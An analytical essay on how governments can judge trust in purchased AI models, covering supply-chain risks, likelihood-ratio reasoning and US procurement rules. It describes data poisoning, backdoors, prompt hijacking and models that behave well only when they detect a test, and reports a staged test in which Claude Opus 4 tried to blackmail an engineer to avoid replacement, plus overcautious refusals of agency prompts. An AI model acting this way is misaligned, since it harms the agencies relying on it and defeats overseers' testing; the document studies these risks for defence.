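# What evidence should make a government trust an AI vendor's model

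## What a government relies on when it buys an AI model

Government agencies use large language models for intelligence analysis, policy research, programming and military operations. These programs respond to written requests with text, computer code or actions in other software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week. Agencies mostly buy these models rather than train their own. The organization that trains a model is its developer. The vendor sells the government the model or a product built on it, and may also be the developer.

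A developer trains a model by running a large body of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve its outputs. These weights, rather than rules someone wrote in advance, determine how the model responds, and an inspector who has a copy of them cannot read them the way a programmer reads source code. An agency therefore relies on indirect evidence: who owns the vendor, what security certificates it holds, test results, records of the training data, the developer's working practices, and how the model has behaved elsewhere. The value of each kind of evidence depends on what the agency fears and who had the opportunity to cause it.

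### From training data to the agency's desk

Developers gather text and code from the public web and pay data firms to supply or label more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names Scale AI and Mercor as two such firms. Developers can also train on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code file can attempt data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the model learns an unwanted behavior. This requires no access to the developer's premises. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. An agency that buys a model normally sees none of its training data.

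The developer has the most power over how the model behaves. It chooses the data, trains the model, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An employee with the right access, or an intruder with that employee's password, can interfere at this stage. Developers also make several versions of one model, and a good test result for one version may not hold for another that shares its name. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offers a separate line called Claude Gov to national-security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

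The next party is the host, usually a cloud company, which stores the weights on its machines, passes requests to the model and returns the answers. The host can log that traffic, put filters around the model or swap one version for another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on hidden behavior in AI, lists tampering on hosted platforms alongside poisoned data and interference during in-house development. An agency can also host the model itself. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes a self-contained appliance on the user's premises, but an outside integrator may still set it up, and several other firms supply the hardware and the software the model runs on.

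In many purchases a contractor, called the integrator, then turns the model into a product. The integrator writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every request, connects databases and tools, and sometimes fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little more on the integrator's own material. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) counts any firm that modifies another's model as a "downstream" developer. The label fits because the original developer never tested the modified model. Faults can also come from the original developer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in one update to a popular model can reach many products when the firms involved communicate badly.

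One company often does several of these jobs, but *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party can generally see and control only what it manages itself. How much the agency sees depends on how it buys the model.

An agency that buys access to a model through a cloud service can send it any prompt and score the answers, a method called behavioral evaluation. But the agency cannot inspect the model's internal workings, and a version label may be its only sign that the model has changed.

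An agency that uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has its own copy of the file, so it can freeze the model, examine its internals and decline updates. But it usually gets neither the training data nor the training code, so it knows little about the model's provenance, the record of what went into it and who changed it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries published in March 2026, recommends checking a model or dataset against its published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A match shows that the buyer has the file the source released, but it does not reveal what anyone did to that file before release.

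When a model is built into a contractor's product, the agency may have neither the weights nor a direct interface to the model, and may not know which model the product uses. This became a practical problem on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Health and Human Services had to tell its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations told the court that their members faced a compliance crisis because work done with Claude was already part of what they sold.

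Vendors' power to change a model after delivery varies just as much. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access Claude after supplying it to the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) or its contractors. The weights stay fixed, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and an update means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the company's influence as existing "only prior to operational deployment". Customers of an ordinary cloud service have no such protection against later changes unless the contract or the technical setup provides it, so NCSC New Zealand advises buyers to keep a register of approved versions and to test every new one before use.

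Procurement staff already ask about parts of this chain. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a checklist for public buyers, covers where the tool runs, whether it retains or learns from the agency's inputs, who handles updates and how the agency can leave. Few of its questions cover the original training. Official rules are newer still. Will (2026) reported on October 1, in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, that the General Services Administration, the US government's central buying agency, had released terms for immediate use.

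### What can go wrong

Exposure of government data is the most familiar risk. Staff paste documents into the model, and contractors connect databases to it. The vendor or host may keep the data it receives, store it abroad or train on it. An attacker can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, which matters if the agency let someone train on its records.

Foreign control is another state's power to direct or compel a vendor, whether to hand over data, alter the product or cut off service. Anthropic notes in its brief that one of the examples Congress had before it when it wrote its 2018 law on supply-chain security was Kaspersky Lab, a Russian software firm whose products lawmakers feared would give Moscow access to US systems.

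People outside the vendor can attack a model through its inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's safety rules. In a hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in a public comment that the damage grows once agencies use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in other software. A hijacked agent takes actions in the government's name, rather than only giving bad answers as a hijacked chatbot would.

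A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound programs for everyone except users whose files contain a certain phrase. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish backdoors from secret loyalties, in which the model works for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence that a secret loyalty requires, but might soon. They worry less about a planted political slant, because ordinary testing catches it fairly easily.

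A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or methods that its developer and user did not intend and that nobody deliberately planted in it. The parties in the Anthropic case did not dispute that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who train them, or that the danger rises when a model acts with little supervision.

Finally, the model can change or disappear. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Later that month parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Both restrictions came from the US government, not from a foreign power or a vendor acting against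 its customer.

| Risk | What a hostile vendor might do | How it can happen with an honest vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of data | Copy prompts and records on purpose | Intruders break in, or staff store data carelessly |
| Foreign compulsion or cut-off | Cooperate willingly with a foreign state | A foreign law or order leaves it no choice |
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Leave a known weakness open | Outsiders find a trick the developer missed |
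| Backdoor or hidden loyalty | Plant it | An insider, an intruder or poisoned data puts it there |
| Misalignment | Conceal it | Training goes wrong and nobody notices |
| Change or withdrawal | Degrade or disable the model for leverage | The vendor updates, retires or suspends it for business or legal reasons |

Every row has an entry in the right-hand column, and the list of likely attackers in *AI Integrity* supports the same conclusion. Banerjee and Aarne name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations, all of whom could work through a developer that means no harm. Screening out hostile vendors is worthwhile but leaves most of these routes open.

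### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A test result or certificate should increase an agency's trust in a model only to the extent that a sound model is more likely to get it than an unsound one, where "sound" means free of the specific risk being assessed. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the model is sound by its probability if the model is unsound. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is worthless for that risk, however official it looks.

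In this invented example, an agency is considering 1,000 models, 20 of which (2%) have a backdoor. It runs a test that 99% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones pass. About 970 clean models and 18 backdoored ones pass. About 1.8% of the models that passed (18 of 988) therefore have a backdoor, only slightly less than the 2% before the test.

Now suppose a different test passes 95% of clean models and only 20% of backdoored ones. This time 931 clean models pass and 4 backdoored ones do, which puts the remaining risk at 4 in 935, or about 0.4%. The test is harsher on innocent vendors, since it rejects 49 clean models in order to catch 16 bad ones, and it is far more informative. The same sums are quicker in odds:

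odds that the model is sound, after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 49 to 1. The weak test has a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and raises them to about 54 to 1. The strong test has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, and raises them to about 233 to 1.

The pass rate among bad models is harder to measure than the pass rate among ordinary models, which anyone can find by running the test and counting the passes. To learn how often backdoored models pass, researchers have to plant backdoors themselves, and a real attacker may build something different. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a bad model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it passes about as often as a good one, and the ratio of the two pass rates approaches 1.

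Repeating a test helps less than the formula implies, because the ratios can be multiplied only when the results are independent. If they were, passing the strong test twice would cut the risk to 0.09%. But a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test stays inactive both times.

The ratio also changes with the risk. In June 2025 Claude received a high-level authorization from FedRAMP, the US program that reviews the security controls of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The authorization is real evidence about the risk of data exposure but almost none about backdoors, because a model that had a backdoor before it was deployed could run on the same secure servers.

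### Trust in the vendor and trust in the model

This distinction was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to an official memorandum, Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations. By the summer the government had dropped that claim. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust". The court saw no basis for expecting sabotage, noted that many defense suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions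 in an update, and ruled the designation unlawful.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given the limits built into the model and an unresolved contract dispute. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, one judge stressed that "the model is unpredictable", while the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust.

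A government may have several worries about an AI model, and they call for separate evidence. If the worry is that the model is unpredictable, changing vendors will not help, because competing models are opaque too. If the worry is what Anthropic might do to the next version, no test of the current one can settle it. Even an honest developer may fail to report a backdoor that came in with its training data, because it may not know the backdoor exists. Even if a model passes every test, the results do not show what the vendor does with the agency's prompts.

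An agency's knowledge of the vendor sets its starting estimate of the risk, and evidence about the model raises or lowers that estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suspicion of a vendor raises the estimated risk of a backdoor from 2% to 10%. A pass on the strong test lowers it to 2.3%, roughly the risk for a trusted vendor's model before any test. A pass on the weak test lowers it only to 9.2%, so an agency that has only weak tests is in effect choosing by the vendor's reputation. If the vendor ran the test itself, doubt about the vendor both raises the starting estimate and makes the reported pass weaker evidence.

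## What US procurement rules ask of AI vendors

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies buy AI, and the agencies turn those rules into contract terms that bind vendors. Some of the most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies order from. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, went through two public drafts in 2026 and took effect on October 19.

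### The White House memos

OMB's memo M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. Much of its guidance would suit any large software contract, such as settling who owns the data, avoiding dependence on one supplier and monitoring the product after purchase. A vendor needs the agency's explicit consent before training a commercial model on non-public government data. The memo also sets a preference for AI "developed and produced in the United States". That preference has some bearing on foreign control but little on data poisoning, because American developers draw on the same public web as everyone else.

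M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, the model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Under the second, ideological neutrality, the model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

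A vendor has to supply an acceptable-use policy, a system card or something similar (the developer's published account of the model's abilities, tests and known faults), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer shaped the model's answers during training, how it tested for bias, what controls customers can set, and whether another company modified the model. OMB advised agencies not to demand the model's weights. This protects the developer's most valuable secret and avoids putting a copy on an agency's server, where intruders could steal it. But an agency that follows the advice cannot inspect the internals of a closed model, so it has to judge the model by its outputs and documentation.

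Agencies had until March 2026 to write the memo into their purchasing rules. The Energy Department implemented it through a letter in May. The optional questions about training are the closest either memo comes to covering how a model is made. They are meant to detect political slant, which worries Banerjee and Aarne less than backdoors do.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

On March 6, 2026, GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of standing contracts. The nine-page draft covered any purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a second draft on June 17. In the accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments until August 3 and left open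 what form the final clause would take. It also held listening sessions. At one, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, officials said the aim was to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which is faster than formal rulemaking. A class deviation departs from GSA's own regulation and stands as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that governs these deviations, lets contracting staff use the new wording immediately, before it becomes mandatory. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

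In March, GSA proposed a clause titled as safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems". From June, the title referred instead to "Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The new title describes the clause better, since even the March draft's most specific requirements were about data. Under that draft, contractors could not train models on government data or use it for advertising. They had to keep it separate from other customers' data, log and justify each time a person looked at it, and delete it when the contract ended.

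GSA also narrowed the clause's scope. The June draft covered contracts in which a language model would process government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that "processed by" was too unclear a trigger. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause applies when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. This includes chatbots, agents and office software with AI built in. The clause generally doesn't cover a contractor's own internal use of AI.

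### Foreign models and components

The March draft required contractors to use only American AI systems and banned components that non-US entities had "manufactured, developed, or controlled". Read literally, this would have ruled out a large part of the market, because AI products depend on open-source code that people in many countries write. Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that critics objected because the ban covered even open-source data and research.

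In June GSA dropped the American-only rule. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the terms on foreign compulsion that replaced it. The criteria in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) also include US-entity status and an allowance for incidental components. The new approach targets foreign control better, because a foreign state's power over a vendor comes from ownership and law, and the nationality of a programmer who once contributed to a code library is weak evidence of either.

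Contractors still disliked parts of it. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed a shift toward "risk-based foreign-ownership screening" but said the duties that would pass down to open-weight developers were unworkable (PSC 2026). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, wanted GSA to replace absolute wording on foreign components and on "no security risk" with a graded standard modeled on the risk framework of NIST, the national standards institute. ACT had a good case on "no security risk". No developer can honestly promise that a model carries no security risk, so a buyer who insists on that promise drives away careful firms and keeps careless ones. The promise could therefore be evidence against trusting a vendor's model, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

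Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA gave way in part by adding exemptions to the clause now in force. The clause still has requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but a prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) need not pass them down for open-source components or for fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. Open-weight models are not exempt.

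GSA accepts openness here as a partial substitute for knowing who is behind a model. This makes sense up to a point, because outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data, while an open-weight model comes without its training history. But a model can meet the definition of fully open without anyone having inspected its data.

GSA can also act on foreign ownership without using the AI clause. Under the supply-chain changes announced in GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), contracting officers may remove a product, decline to extend a contract or terminate it if the vendor cannot reduce a risk GSA has identified.

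### Refusals and political slant

In March GSA also wanted a license to use each AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and wanted to bar the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discussed this alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which reportedly began with a demand to permit use for "all lawful purposes". By June GSA had pulled back from the broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

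An exception weakened the March ban on refusals by sparing contractors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights. Many refusals come from training and are encoded in the weights. A vendor could have complied by changing its usage policy, filters and standing instructions, and the model might still have declined the same requests.

The rules on ideological bias took longer to settle. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to follow the two unbiased-AI principles and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. Kramarczyk and Robbins describe the June wording as stricter. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) made the principles one of their main complaints. GSA then cut most of the language. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts"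 to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to indicate uncertainty.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the cut with "Hallelujah," according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). She thought the earlier requirement was unworkable both technically and contractually. GSA could not drop it entirely because the executive order still binds agencies, so contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods that relate to the principles.

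The government also keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that worries civil-liberties lawyers. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but told Will that ideological content could mean "very different things to different people". CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries said officials still had some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though less than before. If two officials can score the same answer differently, a failed test is weaker evidence because it reflects the official's opinion as well as the model's behavior, and the vendor cannot know what to fix.

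### Documents, changes, incidents and tests

Under the March draft, the government could request system cards, known biases and limitations, performance figures, an account of how the system makes decisions, and anything else an agency needed to judge the system's "performance, risks, and effectiveness". That last item could have covered backdoors if an official thought to ask. But the contractor had to provide only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so an agency could not make a developer investigate something the developer had never looked into. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets. A separate provision in the March draft required contractors to disclose, within 30 days after award, every AI system they were using and to state whether anyone had modified it to satisfy a foreign government's rules.

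For AI agents, GSA also wanted a record of the steps between a request and a result. The March draft called for summaries of intermediate actions, the reasons for sending a request to one model over another, and links to retrieved sources. The final version requires less. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reads it as covering only what the system already records, and notes its warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sound, because a log of which files an agent opened and which commands it ran can expose a hijacking after the fact but is much less useful for working out why the agent acted.

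The March terms on model changes remain nearly intact. Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. If the contractor finds that a change has materially increased bias, weakened the safety guardrails or made the answers worse, it has seven days from that finding to tell the government, so it doesn't have to report a change that nobody notices. Zava points out that the agency may already have been using the changed model for some time before the contractor identifies the problem.

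Contractors that resell another company's model have less control over its retirement. When the original provider decides to withdraw it, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, which left them 61 days to replace it in every product built on it.

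The March draft gave contractors 72 hours from discovery to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They also had to send daily updates until the incident was resolved and preserve logs for 90 days if government data was involved. If these steps conflicted with FedRAMP's, the FedRAMP steps applied. According to Wiley, the final clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. Deadlines of this kind suit break-ins, which usually leave traces, but a backdoor that entered a model during training may leave none until an attacker uses it.

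The most valuable term for an agency is its right to run its own tests, because they provide the only evidence under the clause that the vendor does not produce. In March GSA reserved the right to assess a system at any time with its own benchmarks, on the product as its employees actually use it. It could also keep those benchmarks secret, which would prevent the vendor from training the model to pass them. The final clause keeps the right to test but requires only "best efforts" from the contractor in supplying the tools.

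Agencies have the right to test a model but are not required to, and as Zava points out, an evaluation window is no use to an agency without its own test suite. Even an agency that runs a benchmark for bias or truthfulness won't catch a backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

### Which risks the duties cover

GSA's most consequential concession narrowed who has to comply. The June draft assigned duties by role, so they reached every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the chain, including firms with no contract of their own. Nvidia objected, and its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote in comments that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA agreed, and a subcontractor now has duties under the clause only if it processes, transmits or handles government data.

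This rule is right for data exposure, because a firm that never touches the data cannot leak it, but it focuses on the wrong firms for backdoors and misalignment, since those risks come from whoever trained the model. A developer that gives its weights to a cloud host and never sees an agency's prompts may fall outside the definition, and Anthropic's arrangement with the Department of War is similar. The prime contractor must still make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, but it usually knows no more than the agency does about how the developer trained the model.

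The table sorts the main terms of the clause in force by the risk each one chiefly addresses.

| Term of the clause | Risk it chiefly addresses |
|---|---|
| Limits on who may see or use government data, including records that reveal how the government works | Exposure of data |
| Documented deletion at the end of the contract, including fine-tuned weights and backups | Exposure of data |
| Vetting of subcontractors that handle government data | Exposure of data |
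| Requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control | Foreign control |
| Reasonable efforts toward accurate and objective answers | Errors and political slant |
| Documents on "unbiased AI" testing, on request | Political slant |
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | Change or withdrawal |
| Seven-day notice of weaker guardrails or worse answers | Change; jailbreaks |
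| Summaries of an agent's recorded actions | Hijacking, after the event |
| The government's right to run its own tests | Any fault the tests bring out |
| 72-hour notice of a material violation | Breach of the other terms |
| The government's right to suspend use at any time | Any risk, once the agency knows of it |

None of these twelve terms requires a contractor to look for backdoors, report on misalignment or show how the developer protected its training process from tampering. The fuller March draft didn't require these things either. With luck, three of the terms could help an agency detect a problem. Its own tests might reveal a fault, a log might show an AI agent doing something nobody asked for, or a contractor might notice that a new version was less restrained.

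GSA could fairly answer that it set out to write a data clause. An agency spokesperson told Will that the revisions were meant to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify definitions and "improve commercial workability". Contractors had asked for more. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, and PSC asked for a phased start, but the clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA posted it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, acknowledged many improvements but thought several terms could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. That would be a serious problem, because an agency with fewer vendors has less reason to reject a doubtful one. But it does not explain the missing questions, since asking a handful of developers how they guard their training runs would burden far fewer firms than a data-handling rule for every subcontractor.

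### What vendor paperwork is worth

Much of what an agency receives under these rules is the developer's own account of its model, such as a system card. A system card is most believable when it is unflattering. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in a staged test the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, which the company had no commercial reason to invent. When a card reports no such behavior, the reader cannot tell whether the developer tested for it and found nothing, tested badly, or never tested.

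A card can also describe a different product from the one being sold, because it covers the model as the developer released it, before any integrator modified it. A contractor that forwards the card is also passing along claims about tests it did not run.

The law gives vendors reasons to be truthful. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for federal money, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A willful false statement to the government can also be a crime. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the federal acquisition rules, the government can suspend or debar a contractor, shutting it out of government work for a time. The GSA clause's own financial remedy is much smaller. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of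 removing the system, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

The wording of the promises weakens all of these penalties. "Reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" describe how hard a contractor tried, so if the model is inaccurate, the government has to show that the effort fell short, which is much harder than showing that the answers were wrong. The penalties for dishonesty also depend on what the company knew, and a developer may not know about a backdoor that came in with its data.

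The agency in the earlier example starts with odds of 49 to 1 that a model has no backdoor. Suppose it adds a question to the contract about whether the developer knows of any backdoor in the model. Every developer with a clean model answers no. Assume, using invented numbers, that one in ten developers with a backdoored model knows about the backdoor, and that half of those would admit it. Then 95% of the developers with backdoored models also answer no. The likelihood ratio of a "no" is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the odds rise to about 52 to 1.

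Suppose the penalties are severe enough that every developer who knows of a backdoor admits it. The other 90% don't know of one, so they still answer no in good faith. The ratio reaches 1.11 and the odds about 54 to 1, no better than the weak test. Harsher penalties cannot raise the odds further, because they only affect the answers of developers who know of a backdoor.

Asking a developer what it has done is more useful than asking what it knows. A developer that never searched its training data for poisoned material can truthfully say it found none, but it has no record of a search to show. It also knows whether it searched, so a false answer would be a lie the law can punish. An agency could ask who had permission to change the training code, what the developer did to look for planted behavior, and which outsiders checked the work. The agency would have to add those questions to the contract,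 since none of the twelve terms in the table requires an answer to them.

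## Evidence about who owns and controls the vendor

Ownership is easier to check than a vendor's account of its own model, which is only as reliable as the vendor's knowledge and honesty. Company registers, share records and the address of the head office usually show which government has power over a firm, and an agency can look them up before testing the model. Governments used this kind of evidence against makers of phone networks and antivirus software long before they bought language models.

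### The case for judging by ownership

The main argument for considering who controls a vendor is that a state may compel the vendor to act against its customers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. A Chinese developer with no ill will toward its foreign customers could still be ordered to hand over their data or alter a model, and it could not warn them. Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, obtained legal opinions that Chinese law gives the state no power to order a backdoor. That may be a fair reading of the law, but it gives a foreign buyer little assurance, because a company that wanted to refuse an order would have to fight it in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

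Democracies also compel their companies. US intelligence law can oblige an American cloud provider to hand over foreigners' messages in secret, and the June 2026 export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for every customer. But a company in a democracy can challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued the Department of War five days after receiving notice of its designation, and a judge blocked most of the measures against the company before the end of the month. A European ministry that buys an American model still has to assess what the US government could force the vendor to do, just as an American agency has to assess the Chinese government's power over a Chinese vendor.

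Ownership also serves as a proxy for intent, because no test of today's model can show what the owner plans for the next one, and it can affect legal recourse. Fraud penalties give American vendors a reason to be truthful because a US court can seize a domestic firm's money and question its engineers, but the court has little power over a developer in Hangzhou with no American assets.

### Huawei and ZTE

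US lawmakers treat Huawei and ZTE as the warning for AI. In 2012 the House intelligence committee called their equipment a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, according to a November 2026 joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. Congress eventually had to pay to remove the equipment. It set aside $1.9 billion at the end of 2020, but the carriers' costs were far higher, and by the end of 2024 the program had grown to about $5 billion.

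From 2010 Britain tried to establish trust in Huawei's equipment by inspecting it. Huawei paid for a center in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined its code, later under a government-led oversight board. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering faults and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. British officials did not attribute the faults to interference by the Chinese state. The next year Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, after US sanctions had made the company's supply of chips uncertain.

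The British experience strengthens the case for judging vendors by who owns them. Inspectors had access to source code for years, but they did not find a state backdoor and could not rule one out. Clearing a Chinese language model by inspection would be harder, because nobody can read weights the way people read source code.

The comparison with radio equipment is weaker on cost, because replacing a model requires no work on towers and an agency that planned for the switch might do it quickly. The committees answer that replacement can still take months, and that a model is harder to trace than a radio because people can download, adapt and rename it.

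### What the House committees found

The committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the Chinese developers of concern. Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, and received briefings from the two companies and from DoorDash, the delivery platform. They also held classified briefings and closed-door roundtables, consulted American AI developers, and drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI.

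The committees' firmest evidence is about ordinary commercial use. American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at the three companies. Records from three companies can show that the practice exists but not how common it is, and the committees acknowledge in their first finding that much of the use is hard to track. This difficulty should worry a government more than the number of companies using the models, because an agency may unknowingly buy a contractor's product that contains one. In an April letter to Anysphere, quoted by MeriTalk, the chairmen warned that software in government and the defense industry could come to depend on such models.

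The committees also document a state strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described cheap technology exports as a way to create lasting dependence. Some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This is decent evidence that access could become expensive or disappear, but much weaker evidence that anyone has tampered with the models.

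The committees rely more on inference about tampering. Their fifth finding is that the behavior of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is equally true of American models. The chairmen argue that a model carries the influence of those who trained it and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Influence over a developer gives the state an opportunity to alter a model, but an outsider needs further evidence that it has done so. The report has a classified annex, which the public cannot assess.

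Two of the most alarming examples in the chairmen's foreword show the danger of people downloading capable models and attacking others with them, which a ban on government purchases would not stop. In the first, an American developer found that a model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The second is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the fall of 2026, in which an attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

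Smalley reports 12 recommendations from the committees, which want an American program for open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, a standard for establishing where models come from, and an AI bill of materials (an itemized list of the models and other components in a product). They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban depends on the bill of materials, because a contractor cannot honestly certify that a product contains no Chinese model if its suppliers have not disclosed what they used.

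### DeepSeek bans and what they cover

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and governments reacted within weeks. Italy's data-protection authority found the company's answers about its practices inadequate and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order was based on privacy law and protected the general public. Taiwan and Australia barred the service from government agencies and devices on security grounds. In South Korea, several ministries blocked it on their own computers, while the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended. The Czech government banned it from state administration that July, after its cyber agency warned about the Chinese state's access to data.

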